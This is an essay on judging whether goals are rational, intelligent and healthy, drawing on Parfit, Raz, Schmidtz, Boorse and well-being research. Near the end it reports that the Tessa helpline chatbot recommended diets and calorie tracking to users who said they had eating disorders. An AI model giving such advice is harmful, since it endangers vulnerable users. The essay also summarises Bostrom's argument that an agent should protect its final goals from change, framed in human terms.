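Derek Parfit thought that some final preferences are irrational even when they involve no mistake about facts or means. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone. Parfit thought the man's preference irrational because the day of the week gives him no reason to care less about agony.

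Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of understanding the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday. On Monday he might pay £1 to have agony on Tuesday instead of a pinprick on Wednesday, and on Tuesday morning he might pay £1,000 to cancel the agony. An instrumentalist can find fault with a man whose earlier and later selves keep defeating each other's plans, so this version of the case doesn't show that his indifference is irrational in itself.

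In the other version, the man remains indifferent when Tuesday arrives. He feels the sensations but doesn't mind them, so it is doubtful that he is suffering at all. He is very strange, but it is harder to say what he has got wrong. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, so someone with strange but fully coherent values would be making no mistake. On her view, we find the man irrational partly because we picture somebody like ourselves, who would regret the choice.

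A third version is possible, in which the man loathes the pain on Tuesday but still believes he scheduled it sensibly. He would then be consistent and in agony, which seems to be the hardest case for Street. She can still say that, by his own standards, he has no reason to choose differently. Parfit's supporters will reply that agony gives anyone a reason to avoid it, but instrumentalists reject that claim.

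### Making preferences and ends fit together

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick tried to go beyond Hume by proposing conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, whatever they are about. Her preferences should form a consistent ordering. She should on the whole prefer having the preferences she has, unlike an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug. Unless she has a special reason not to, she should also want what she needs to choose anything at all, such as life and some freedom. And she shouldn't adopt a goal she knows she can't reach, although she may still wish for it.

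Nozick's conditions allow us to criticise a set of preferences itself, as well as the means chosen to satisfy it. An instrumentalist can accept several of the conditions as useful for getting whatever one wants, and can ask why the others should bind someone who doesn't care about them. The conditions also place few limits on what people want. A man who counts blades of grass, is glad that he wants to and looks after his health so that he can continue would meet them all.

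In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson proposed that people can revise their ends, which they often hold vaguely, by specifying more exactly what those ends involve. Suppose a cellist wants to be a serious musician and a good father, and assumes that a serious musician tours for most of the year. If he reconsiders what he values in music, he may decide that being serious means playing difficult pieces well with people he admires. He can do that in a local quartet, without touring. He has changed his idea of what the end is, rather than found a better means to it.

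Someone could use specification as an excuse, for example by "specifying" honesty as telling the truth only when doing so does them no harm. Richardson therefore requires the new version to fit the person's other commitments and to keep what mattered in the old one. An instrumentalist may still doubt that specification is reasoning about final ends. Schmidtz makes a related objection to some interpreters of Aristotle when he points out that a man can choose a tie to go with his suit without asking whether he should wear a suit. Similarly, the cellist may only have worked out what would count as being a serious musician. The objection is weaker if no version of the two ends lets him pursue both, because he then has to reconsider whether he wants them.

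### Finding something to live for

Schmidtz argues that people can choose final ends rationally by means–end reasoning alone. For example, a teenager named Kate wants to settle on a career but doesn't yet know which. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She chooses surgery as a means of settling on a career, and in time she practises it for its own sake, which makes it a final end.

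A surgeon's wish to find a career can disappear once she has one without making the career pointless, because she doesn't go on practising surgery in order to settle on a career. If she had wanted to be a surgeon only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige.

Schmidtz sees choosing a career, a spouse or an ideal as part of a broader aim, finding things to live for. Having things to live for strengthens a person's will to survive, and survival lets her pursue them. The justification is therefore circular, and no end is simply taken as given. Schmidtz doesn't think the circle is vicious, because each link is a factual claim about what helps people. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at first and then leaves behind.

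An evaluator can also compare final ends in this way. Someone who makes intoxication his end damages his ability to pursue anything else, or even to care about it, and other people can no longer depend on him. An end can be too easy, since few people would build model ships if each took a moment to assemble. It can also be too large. A person may find more to live for in coaching children's football than in trying to end world hunger, even if she thinks hunger matters more. If several ends remain and there is no reason to prefer one, it can still be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, because waiting has drawbacks too.

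Instrumentalists can accept all of this because it uses only instrumental reasoning, which can't settle whether an end is worth having. Schmidtz himself concludes that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". For example, revenge can give a man a reason to get up every morning, and staying alive lets him pursue it, so his ends would support one another much as Kate's do.

### Why wanting a goal doesn't justify it

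Adopting a worthless or evil goal doesn't improve it, though people often defend a goal by pointing out that it is theirs. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that adopting a goal doesn't in itself create a reason to pursue it. For example, a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to buy poison by making his victim's death his goal.

But ignoring one's own goals is plainly some kind of fault. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but never intends to make one. She is at fault in some way whether or not she should buy the car. Broome and R. Jay Wallace explain such cases by a rule that a person must either take the means to a goal or give up the goal. Raz objects that if she has a reason to do one or the other, then taking the means is one way of complying with it. The murderer could also comply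 by buying poison, so he would have some reason to buy it after all.

Raz's own explanation, which develops one by Michael Bratman, is that the woman's ability to respond to what she sees as reasons has malfunctioned. Eyesight can likewise be faulty even when there is nothing worth seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this explains too little, because people who notice such a conflict in themselves feel not only that they are malfunctioning but also that they must change something.

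Adopting a goal can still lead to new reasons to pursue it. Suppose two films are equally worth seeing and a man decides on the first. His decision doesn't make it the better choice, but if he then buys a ticket, he has a new reason to see that film. An evaluator should therefore ask what has changed since someone adopted a goal, as well as how committed she is to it.

Raz openly assumes that some reasons come from the value of things, so he doesn't refute someone who thinks all reasons come from desires. That person can say that the murderer does have a reason to buy poison, and that everyone else has an excellent reason to stop him. Raz also distinguishes goals from desires, since people want many things they never set out to get. So desires might create reasons even if goals don't.

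### Beliefs and feasibility

These arguments suggest six tests for a choice of goal. The least contested is whether the chooser's beliefs about the goal are true, since even Hume thought that reason could correct false beliefs. For example, a woman might want to become a lighthouse keeper in Britain because she thinks the work would be solitary and useful. Britain automated its last staffed lighthouse in 1998, so the job no longer exists. If she could have found this out in a minute, her choice was careless. If every source she consulted was wrong, the goal is still a mistake, but she may have reasoned well.

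Next, an evaluator can ask whether the goal is feasible. Schmidtz notes that this depends partly on circumstances, since playing chess can be a career only where somebody will pay for it. A goal can be intelligent even if it is unlikely to succeed. For example, a student with a 2% chance of joining a major orchestra may be choosing intelligently when she pursues it if she knows the odds, would enjoy the years of training and could teach if she failed.

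Goals that seem impossible are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Some philosophers would call this combination irrational, though many people would admire him, and his determination might help him hold out longer. So failing the feasibility test counts heavily against a goal if only success would make it worthwhile, but less if the attempt itself has value.

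### Consistency and the money pump

The chooser's goals should also be consistent with one another. If she intends to spend all of August in Norway and all of August in Peru, she can't do both. Goals can also conflict less obviously, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a woman choosing an evening class prefers violin to Spanish, Spanish to pottery and pottery to violin. She has a place in the violin class and will pay £5 to exchange any class for one she prefers. She pays £5 to move from violin to pottery, £5 to move to Spanish and £5 to move back to violin. She now has the class she started with, is £15 poorer and would make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

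Someone could innocently arrive at these preferences by ranking the classes in three ways and, for each pair, preferring the class that ranks higher in at least two.

| Consideration | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Violin | Spanish | Pottery |
| Usefulness | Spanish | Pottery | Violin |
| Company | Pottery | Violin | Spanish |

Suppose a woman is choosing between classes in violin, Spanish and pottery. Violin beats Spanish on enjoyment and company, Spanish beats pottery on enjoyment and usefulness, and pottery beats violin on usefulness and company. Her ranking on each consideration is consistent, but if she compares the classes in pairs and prefers the one that wins on more considerations, she prefers violin to Spanish, Spanish to pottery, and pottery to violin. She could avoid this circle by deciding how much each consideration matters and giving each class a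 total score.

The money pump fails if she knows that there will be exactly three offers, because she can work backwards. If she accepted the second offer, she would also accept the third, which would return her to violin. She prefers pottery to violin, so she should take the first offer, refuse the second and stay in pottery. She then pays only £5 for a class she prefers to the one she had. Wlodek Rabinowicz has described a longer series of offers that can exploit even someone who looks ahead, but she could still refuse to trade with strangers who keep making her offers.

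Even without a trader, circular preferences are a practical problem for her, because whichever class she chooses, she prefers another. She can't tell from the circle which preference she should change. If she liked violin best last year and likes pottery best this year, she has changed her mind, which is different from having circular preferences. She also doesn't need a preference between every pair of goals, since she may be unable to compare violin with having a child. Instrumentalists can accept the consistency test, but passing it is no great achievement, since the man seeking revenge might be more consistent than most people.

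### Reflection and revision

A goal is stable under reflection if the chooser would keep it after thinking about what it involves and how they came to have it. For example, a man might realise that he wants a law degree mainly to outdo his sister. If the wish fades once he admits this, it was a poor basis for a career. An evaluator can test whether the goal is stable by asking him a month later if he still wants the degree, or by asking after he has described in detail what he would do instead.

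This test is more contested because it gives special weight to what people want when they are reflecting. An instrumentalist may say that a reflective desire is just one more desire, and that if the man still wants to beat his sister once he stops reflecting, it isn't clear why his calmer desire should take priority. Reflection may also fail to change a goal because someone reflects badly, as fanatics can when they think about their goals at length without giving any of them up.

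An evaluator may therefore also ask whether the chooser would revise the goal if she learned something that counted against it. Raz holds that a rational person must be able to stick to her conclusions, rather than keep thinking the alternatives are better, and to reconsider them when appropriate, rather than be stubborn. The two tests are compatible if the chooser would keep the goal despite boredom and social pressure but give it up in response to good evidence against it.

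Hardly anyone objects to revising instrumental goals, but Bostrom gives an argument against revising final ones. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. For example, a mother who cares above all about her children should refuse a pill that would make her care only about counting grass, because her children would go hungry even though she would be happy.

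The argument is weaker for someone who isn't sure what her final goals are. Bostrom suggests that this may be why people often let theirs drift. He also describes cases in which an agent would do well to change a final goal. For example, if others could see her motives, she might want to become someone who keeps promises for their own sake, because people would then trust her. Like Kate, she would adopt a final end for the sake of something else. So refusing to revise a final goal isn't always stupid, and the evaluator needs to find out what the chooser thinks she would lose by changing it.

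### The worth of the end itself

The most contested test is whether the goal is worth pursuing. The grass-counter could pass every other test. He knows what grass is, he can count it, he wants nothing that interferes with counting, he has reflected on his life, and he would stop if someone gave him what he considered a good reason.

Whether the evaluator can still find fault with the grass-counter's reasoning depends on what reasons are. Realists, as Wallace and Kiesewetter describe them, think there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that people can get these facts wrong when they deliberate. A realist can say that the grass-counter has failed to see that his project is trivial, much as someone might fail to see that an argument is invalid. Expressivists think that calling the project worthless expresses an attitude, such as a plan never to live like that. An expressivist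 can call it worthless with complete conviction, but does not claim to have detected a fact that the grass-counter missed. Kantian constructivists think that certain principles bind everyone who acts, so they can criticise an end that conflicts with those principles, whatever the person wants.

An evaluator can't avoid this dispute by using the word "intelligent". If she means that the chooser reasoned well from what he cares about, she doesn't need to judge whether the goal is worthwhile, and the grass-counter may have chosen intelligently. If she means that he also recognised what is worth caring about, she needs a view about worth and should say what it is. Goals that harm other people also raise the question of what morality requires.

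### Inventing goals

None of these tests gives credit for thinking of a goal in the first place. Molinaro and Collins (2023) point out in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that computational theories of learning and decision-making often take goals as given. They argue that this omission matters because setting a goal affects how people represent a situation, which actions they treat as available, and what counts as a reward.

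Some cognitive scientists see inventing goals, even silly ones, as part of what makes human thought powerful. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, observe that people often pursue peculiar goals with no obvious use, even for gaining information. They argue that such goals are valuable because they contain structured information that supports thinking and planning. By checking ideas against a goal, people can come up with new ideas that go beyond what they know or have observed.

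A children's game shows how this could work. Suppose a girl decides to cross the living room without touching the floor. She can now judge each idea by whether it helps her do that. The sofa is a good start, the rug is forbidden, and a cushion will do if she can throw it far enough and still reach it. She may discover that a tea tray slides on carpet. If someone had told her to think of something interesting, she would have had much less to guide her. Chu notes in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* that many animals play, but that human play stands out for the diversity of its goals.

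Evidence that odd goals improve thinking is still limited. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a "speculative possibility" that people find this kind of play rewarding because it supports thinking. It adds that someone watching a child chase a pretend monster, or an adult play solitaire, may be unsure whether the activity serves any valuable end. Researchers could test the idea by having some people spend an hour on invented problems and others spend it on useful ones, then comparing how well the two groups solve new problems.

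Even if the idea is right, being good at inventing goals is different from being good at choosing them. Suppose each goal a person invents has an independent 5% chance of being worth serious effort. With ten goals, the chance that at least one is worthwhile is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and with a hundred goals it is about 0.99. But if she picks one at random, her chance of picking a worthwhile goal is 5% in both cases. Her inventiveness helps only if she can tell good goals from bad. Suppose she recognises every worthwhile goal but mistakenly approves 10% of the others. The share of approved goals that are worthwhile is then, on average,

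0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

Her judgement has raised her chance of choosing a worthwhile idea from 5% to about 34%, which a longer list alone could not do. But she also needs to come up with many ideas, because with only ten there is a 60% chance that none is worth choosing.

A foolish goal may also be worth pursuing briefly as play, but not for a lifetime. The girl can learn something by taking the lava seriously until supper, and she loses little if the goal is pointless. An engineer who spends thirty years on a perpetual-motion machine may have many clever ideas that other people find useful. But physics rules out the machine, and he might have had just as many ideas working on a better-chosen problem.

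## Judging whether a goal is healthy

A healthy goal supports the chooser's functioning or well-being. A goal can support one without the other, so an evaluator should say which one is at issue. A badly chosen goal may also do the chooser no harm. An engineer who spends thirty years on a perpetual-motion machine has chosen badly, but he may have slept well, seen his friends and enjoyed nearly every day in the workshop. Another engineer could choose a machine that works and lose his sleep and his marriage over it.

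### Three accounts of health

Doctors have long defined health as the absence of disease, but that definition is little help without a definition of disease. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defines disease by how well the parts of a body function. A part's function is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction within a reference class, which for Boorse is an age group of one sex of a species. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions at least as efficiently as is typical for that class. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. Boorse thinks we can find out whether someone is healthy without deciding what is good for her, because what hearts and kidneys typically do is a biological fact.

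On this view, a goal can be healthy only in the way that a habit can, because it isn't a body part. Smoking, for example, is unhealthy because it tends to produce diseases, not because it is one. Boorse calls this kind of effect instrumental. Instrumental health depends on circumstances. Lucrezia Borgia supposedly took increasing doses of arsenic until she could eat the same poisoned dishes as her enemies. Boorse points out that her tolerance made her "the healthiest person at the end of the meal", though it was no gain in health in itself.

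Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Some internal mechanism must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of her culture. Suppose a tiny patch of someone's liver has stopped working and the rest easily makes up for it. Boorse would call this a disease, but Wakefield would not call it a disorder unless it did her some harm. (Boorse's later reply, *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, deals with ten cases that Wakefield considers harmless dysfunctions.)

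Wakefield's definition helps separate unhealthy goals from disorders. A student who stays awake for three nights to win a bet has an unhealthy goal because she harms herself, but she has no disorder if all her internal mechanisms are working as they should. Someone who keeps lowering her target weight because hunger no longer prompts her to eat may have both an unhealthy goal and a disorder.

In *On the Nature of Health* (1987), Lennart Nordenfelt defines health in terms of the whole person. A person is healthy if, in standard circumstances, she can reach her vital goals, those she must reach to be at least minimally happy in the long run. *Health, Illness and Disease* contrasts this kind of holistic theory with Boorse's, in which complete health requires every organ to function normally. On Nordenfelt's account, a woman with a patch of dead liver may be in perfect health, while a man who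 can't get out of bed for months after his wife's death is not, even if a doctor can find nothing wrong with any part of him.

By Nordenfelt's standard, a goal is healthy if pursuing it protects or increases a person's ability to reach her vital goals. She can't become healthier just by wanting less, because her vital goals depend on what would make her happy, not on what she wants. But happiness is an awkward measure for people who have learned through hardship to be content with very little.

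### Common conditions and healthy ones

We can learn little about whether a condition is healthy from how common it is. Red hair is rare and harmless, while tooth decay and hardening of the arteries are diseases that nearly everyone gets. Boorse uses these examples himself, so he does not equate health with being average. He uses a statistical norm for how efficiently the parts of the body work, and counts only falling short of it as disease. A marathon runner's heart is unusual but healthy, because it works better than most hearts.

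Widespread diseases are harder for Boorse to explain. If 90% of adults smoked, the typical lung would be a smoker's lung, and a smoker might seem healthy. Boorse has two replies. First, each part of the body has to work in its usual place, so a hole in a tooth is a disease if most people have no hole at that spot, even if everyone has a hole somewhere. Second, he adds a clause to his definition that counts any limit on functioning caused by something in the environment as a disease. Smoke comes from outside the body, so a smoker's lungs are diseased however many people smoke.

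Even with the extra clause, Boorse accepts that a defect everyone inherited could not be a disease on his view. He has similar trouble with the decline of old age, because he compares old people with one another. He also grants that the exact line between low-normal and diseased is a convention, though he thinks most diseases are unusual wherever one draws it. But *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017) argues that his theory gives doctors too little guidance about where to draw the line, using chronic kidney disease, heart attacks and polycystic ovary syndrome as examples.

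In *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007), Elselijn Kingma raises a deeper problem by asking why we should compare people with others of the same age and sex. If we compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, a scarred liver might count as normal. Most of us would call this the wrong comparison, but it's hard to say why without already knowing that scarred livers are unhealthy. Boorse can answer the simple objection that common conditions can be diseases, but he hasn't shown that biology alone determines the comparison group.

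How common a goal is still has no bearing on whether it is healthy, because Boorse's averages describe how organs such as lungs and livers function, not what people aim for. Winning a drinking game may be a common goal among first-year students, but it is bad for them. Few people set out to learn how to fall safely, though it may be one of the healthiest goals available to a frail man of eighty.

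Many goals go beyond the absence of disease. Boorse doubts that we can rank these goals by how healthy they are, because people have to give up some kinds of excellence to achieve others. For example, nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their genes allow, and no medical fact makes speed healthier than strength. He makes an exception for improvements that make nothing else worse, which a moderate exercise programme might achieve for most people. Otherwise, people have to decide which abilities are worth having, which requires a view about what makes a life go well.

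### Theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that they get what they want, though many count only informed preferences. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

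Suppose a retired postman sets out to write a grammar of a dialect that only eleven people still speak. He wants this more than anything, and he would want it just as much if he knew exactly what the work involved. Most of the work is tedious, and it will take him eight years. During that time he will be less cheerful and see less of his friends than if he had spent his evenings at the bowls club.

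A hedonist would tell him to play bowls, unless finishing the grammar would bring him enough joy to make up for the eight years. A desire theorist would tell him to write the grammar if he has a good chance of finishing it. An objective-list theorist would count the knowledge and achievement in favour of writing the grammar and the neglected friendships against it, and would then have to say how much each matters.

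Suppose the eleven speakers invented the dialect as a joke and the postman dies without finding out. A hedonist would say he lost nothing, since his days felt the same as they would have if the dialect had been real. A desire theorist would say he never got what he wanted, and an objective-list theorist would say he gained no knowledge of the kind he was after. An evaluator who relied on how contented he said he was would miss both of these losses.

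The choice of theory often makes no difference. For example, constant pain is bad under any of the theories, because it is unpleasant, most people want to be rid of it, and it gets in the way of friendship and achievement. The choice is more likely to matter for demanding goals that people care about but don't enjoy.

### Which goals go with well-being

Psychologists have mostly measured well-being without choosing between these theories. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) pooled 105 studies of 70,110 people. The measures of well-being included pleasant feelings, life satisfaction, self-esteem, a sense of purpose and the satisfaction of psychological needs.

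All the studies used versions of a questionnaire called the Aspiration Index, which divides goals into two kinds. Intrinsic aspirations are for personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and physical health. Extrinsic aspirations are for wealth, fame and an attractive image, which depend on rewards or other people's approval. These terms don't match the distinction between final and instrumental ends, since a miser can want wealth for its own sake. According to self-determination theory, on which the questionnaire is based, people need autonomy, competence and close ties with others, and intrinsic goals satisfy these needs directly.

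The table gives the pooled correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. Ill-being covers depression, anxiety, unpleasant feelings and frustrated needs.

| Aspirations | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.24 (62,359 people) | −0.11 (35,471 people) |
| Extrinsic, scored alone | 0.07 (41,994 people) | 0.07 (22,372 people) |
| Extrinsic, relative to all aspirations | −0.22 (2,216 people) | 0.23 (966 people) |

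These effects are typical in size for psychology, but there are many exceptions. A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in intrinsic aspirations are associated with about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in well-being.

People who say that wealth, fame and image are important to them are hardly better or worse off than anyone else. The negative result appears only when researchers score extrinsic aspirations relative to a person's other aspirations, usually by subtracting her average for all seven. If *E* is her average for the three extrinsic aspirations and *I* her average for the four intrinsic ones, the relative score is

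*E* − (3*E* + 4*I*) / 7 = (4/7)(*E* − *I*)

Someone who scores 6 for extrinsic aspirations, such as money and fame, and 3.5 for intrinsic ones, such as growth and friendship, has a relative score of about 1.43. Someone who also scores 6 for extrinsic aspirations but 7 for intrinsic ones has a relative score of about −0.57. So a person can have a high relative score because she wants wealth badly or because she cares little about growth and friendship.

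This makes the correlation of −0.22 less alarming than it looks. Suppose extrinsic aspirations had no connection with well-being at all. When the researchers scored intrinsic aspirations alone, these correlated with well-being at 0.26, and the two kinds of aspiration correlated with each other at 0.24. If both kinds vary equally from person to person, the relative score should then correlate with well-being at

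(0 − 0.26) / √(2 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ −0.21

That is almost the figure in the table, which could therefore reflect the benefits of caring about growth and other people, and wanting money might do no harm. But ill-being correlated at 0.11 with how important people said their extrinsic aspirations were, which is some sign of direct harm.

Bradshaw and colleagues say that extrinsic goals aren't harmful in themselves and that a healthy set of goals could include wanting money for security. They think the harm starts when extrinsic goals crowd out intrinsic ones, a process that Martela et al. also describe in *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations*. An evaluator should therefore look at a person's goals together. An ambition to be rich is more worrying in somebody who hasn't seen her children for months than in somebody who has dinner with them every night.

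Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Only 12 of the 105 studies followed people over time, and only one of those tried to change their aspirations. In that experiment, participants learned about the two kinds of aspiration and reflected on their own intrinsic ones every week for four weeks. Their well-being rose more than a comparison group's. This suggests that focusing on intrinsic goals may help, but it doesn't show that extrinsic ones do harm.

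Unhappiness may also lead people to want money and status. Bradshaw and colleagues think causation probably runs both ways, and they argue that its direction isn't crucial to the usefulness of their results. But the direction does seem to matter, because if loneliness makes a man want to be famous, talking him out of it may leave him just as lonely.

### Culture and income

The meta-analysis has little data to support the claim in its subtitle that the harm of putting extrinsic goals first is "universal". Of the 14 studies behind the correlation of −0.22, 13 included data from North America, two from Eastern Europe and one from Asia. The estimates for Eastern Europe and Asia were also negative (−0.13 and −0.18), but so uncertain that the true values could be zero or slightly positive. One of the studies found that putting extrinsic goals first went with lower well-being among Americans but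 not among Romanians.

Region did make a difference when the researchers scored extrinsic aspirations alone. Their correlation with well-being was 0.15 in Eastern Europe and close to zero in North America and Western Europe. Some psychologists have suggested that wanting money is less of a problem in a developing economy, where money may do more for people. This is plausible, but the regional difference could also come from how people in different countries fill in questionnaires.

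Income is even harder to assess, because most studies didn't report it. Bradshaw and colleagues expected extrinsic goals to be worse for poor people because they have less chance of reaching them. Only one study gave relative scores for a low-income group, and the correlation for that group was −0.05, compared with −0.16 for moderate- and high-income groups. One study can't establish that extrinsic goals are less harmful for poor people, but it gives an evaluator a reason not to tell someone who is behind with the rent that her interest in money is unhealthy.

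### Goals that fit the person

Two people can have the same goal for different reasons. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot proposed in 1999 that a goal is self-concordant if it expresses the person's own interests and values. They asked students to rate how much each of four reasons explained why they pursued each goal: other people wanted them to, they would feel guilty otherwise, they believed the goal was important, or they enjoyed it. A goal's self-concordance score is the sum of the last two ratings minus the sum of the first two.

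Suppose two sisters aim to run ten kilometres and rate each reason from 1 to 7. One dislikes running (1) and half believes it matters (4). She runs because she feels guilty when she doesn't (6) and her doctor nags her (6), so her score is 1 + 4 − 6 − 6 = −7. The other enjoys it (7), thinks it matters (5), feels a little guilty when she misses a run (2) and is under no pressure (1), so she scores 7 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 9.

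Students with more self-concordant goals kept up their efforts for longer and were more likely to reach the goals. Reaching a goal was also associated with a larger rise in well-being if the goal was self-concordant. Sheldon and other colleagues later found that self-concordance was associated with well-being in samples from the United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan. In separate work published in 2004, they found that what people pursued and why they pursued it each helped to predict well-being, so there is some reason to check both.

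Following the students over time makes it less likely that success made them remember their reasons more fondly. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because nobody assigned the students their reasons. Cheerfulness and good support could by themselves lead a student to enjoy her goals, work harder at them and feel better at the end of term. Self-concordance also can't make a goal safe, since a climber may love a route that is likely to kill him.

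### Giving up

Persistence is usually a virtue, but it is harmful when the goal is out of reach. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues have studied two abilities that people need in this situation, disengagement and re-engagement. Disengagement means ending both the effort and the commitment. Someone who stops applying to medical school but still thinks of herself as a failed doctor has ended only the effort. Re-engagement means finding something else worth pursuing.

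Wrosch and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who said they found it easier to let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones tended to report higher well-being. The participants included parents of children with cancer, many of whom had to put earlier plans aside. Gregory Miller and Wrosch later followed 90 adolescents for a year and found that those who could let go more easily had lower levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood.

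A meta-analysis of 31 samples by Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath (2020) found that quality of life correlated only weakly with the ability to disengage from goals (about 0.08) and the ability to re-engage with new ones (about 0.19). In groups at risk of depression, people who gave up goals more easily had slightly more depressive symptoms, whereas in other groups they had fewer. Losing interest in one's goals is a symptom of depression, so giving up easily may sometimes be a sign of illness.

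These studies measured a general tendency and didn't randomly assign people to give up a particular goal. They also can't show whether an individual's goal is unattainable, which is often the hardest thing to judge. They do suggest that people should have something else to turn to before anyone advises them to quit.

### The helpline chatbot

A common and respectable goal, such as losing weight, can be dangerous for some people. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its helpline and directing people to a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. The charity took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline's staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association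 shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023).

Much of the advice from the chatbot, Tessa, would have looked ordinary in a magazine. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes Tessa's suggestions to weigh oneself weekly, track calories and measure body fat with skinfold calipers. The chatbot also warned against losing weight quickly and recommended seeing a professional. But BBC News (2023) described screenshots, posted by users, in which it recommended diets even to people who had said they had an eating disorder. Encouraging people who already struggle with weight stigma to lose more weight can lead to bingeing, purging or severe restriction. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the charity's chief executive said the advice was against its policies and core beliefs.

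Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa as a warning about letting AI systems choose goals for people, and they say it suggested weight-loss goals "proactively". But at least one person who tested it had asked about losing weight, so Tessa may only have helped with a goal she raised. Her case would then be a less clear example of a machine choosing someone's goal, but Tessa's advice would be no safer for a user with an eating disorder. The reports are good evidence of what Tessa recommended, though they don't establish that anyone became ill as a result.

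Some invented numbers show why the same advice can be reasonable in one place and reckless in another. Suppose a weight-loss goal is worth 1 to most people and −30 to someone vulnerable to an eating disorder. If 2% of the people at a gym are vulnerable, the average value of recommending it there is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38

If 60% of the people who contact a helpline are vulnerable, the average value there is

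0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 30 = −17.6

The goal is equally popular in both calculations. Even at the gym, where the average is positive, the goal seriously harms one person in fifty, so a trainer would do better to ask a few questions before recommending it. The trainer can't learn the answers from the goal's label. Bradshaw and colleagues count physical health as an intrinsic aspiration, but they note that some people diet to meet social standards of thinness.

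### Five checks

Evaluators can check much of this without settling what health or well-being is. They can start with functioning, by asking how pursuing the goal will affect the person's body, sleep, concentration and ability to look after herself. The pianist with the sore forearm should find out what six weeks of fast scales would do to it. This check should cover the pursuit as well as the result, because pursuing a goal can cause harm even when reaching it would be good.

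A goal can also be unhealthy because of what happens if the person fails. Two people might each have a one-in-ten chance of opening a successful restaurant. If one would lose a year's savings by failing and the other would lose her house, the second has a much less healthy goal, even though the chance and rewards of success are the same. Some of the harm may be psychological, as when someone has told herself that she is worthless unless she succeeds.

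The damage from failure is easier to limit if the person can stop. Before the person starts, an evaluator can ask what would make her give up and what she would do instead. "If I haven't qualified by thirty, I'll teach" is a good answer. If she can't imagine any result that would make her stop, the evaluator should worry, especially if she has to keep giving up more to continue. A goal that is hard to leave for outside reasons, such as a debt or a long contract, needs more care at the start.

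A goal takes time from other activities, so it helps to ask which ones. Giving up ten hours of television a week probably does less harm than giving up ten hours of sleep or time with the only friend someone sees. A goal can also use up money and attention needed elsewhere. A person may not notice the loss at first, since a friendship can survive a month of neglect more easily than a year.

Last, the evaluator should ask how this person's situation differs from most people's. Previous illness, poverty, grief or addiction can make an otherwise harmless goal risky. For example, a target weight can be risky for someone with an eating disorder. The evaluator can start with general statistics, but should usually give more weight to what the person says about her own history.

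Some of these checks also work for agents that have no welfare, for whom nothing is good or bad. An evaluator can ask whether a goal will wear out a delivery robot's motors, what harm a failure would do, and whether the robot will stop trying to reach an address that doesn't exist. Any harm falls on the robot's owner and customers. Crowding out and individual vulnerability to harm apply only to beings with welfare. A robot's goals can compete for battery time, but it has no needs for them to crowd out. Functioning doesn't require feelings. Boorse applies the idea of disease to plants as well as animals, so a tree can be unhealthy whether or not anything matters to it.

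## Goals chosen for other people or affecting them

A goal can be optimal, intelligent and healthy for the person who chooses it and still be wrong because of how it affects other people. Suppose a dentist decides to dam the stream on his land so he can swim in the lake every morning. He has studied the costs and can afford them, his heart needs the exercise, and nothing else would please him as much. But the stream feeds the wells of the houses downstream, and the dam will dry them up.

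A goal should be judged differently depending on whether the harm it causes is a side effect or part of the goal itself. If a dentist dams a stream to make a place to swim and his neighbours' wells run dry, the dry wells are a side effect, and he could avoid it by swimming at the public pool. If he dammed the stream to drive his neighbours out, the harm would be part of the goal, and no change of method would make the goal acceptable.

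### Limits, interests and required ends

Morality can limit what people may do to achieve their goals. If the neighbours have a right to the water, the dentist may not take it without their consent, however much he would enjoy the lake. Such limits rule out some goals, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones he should choose.

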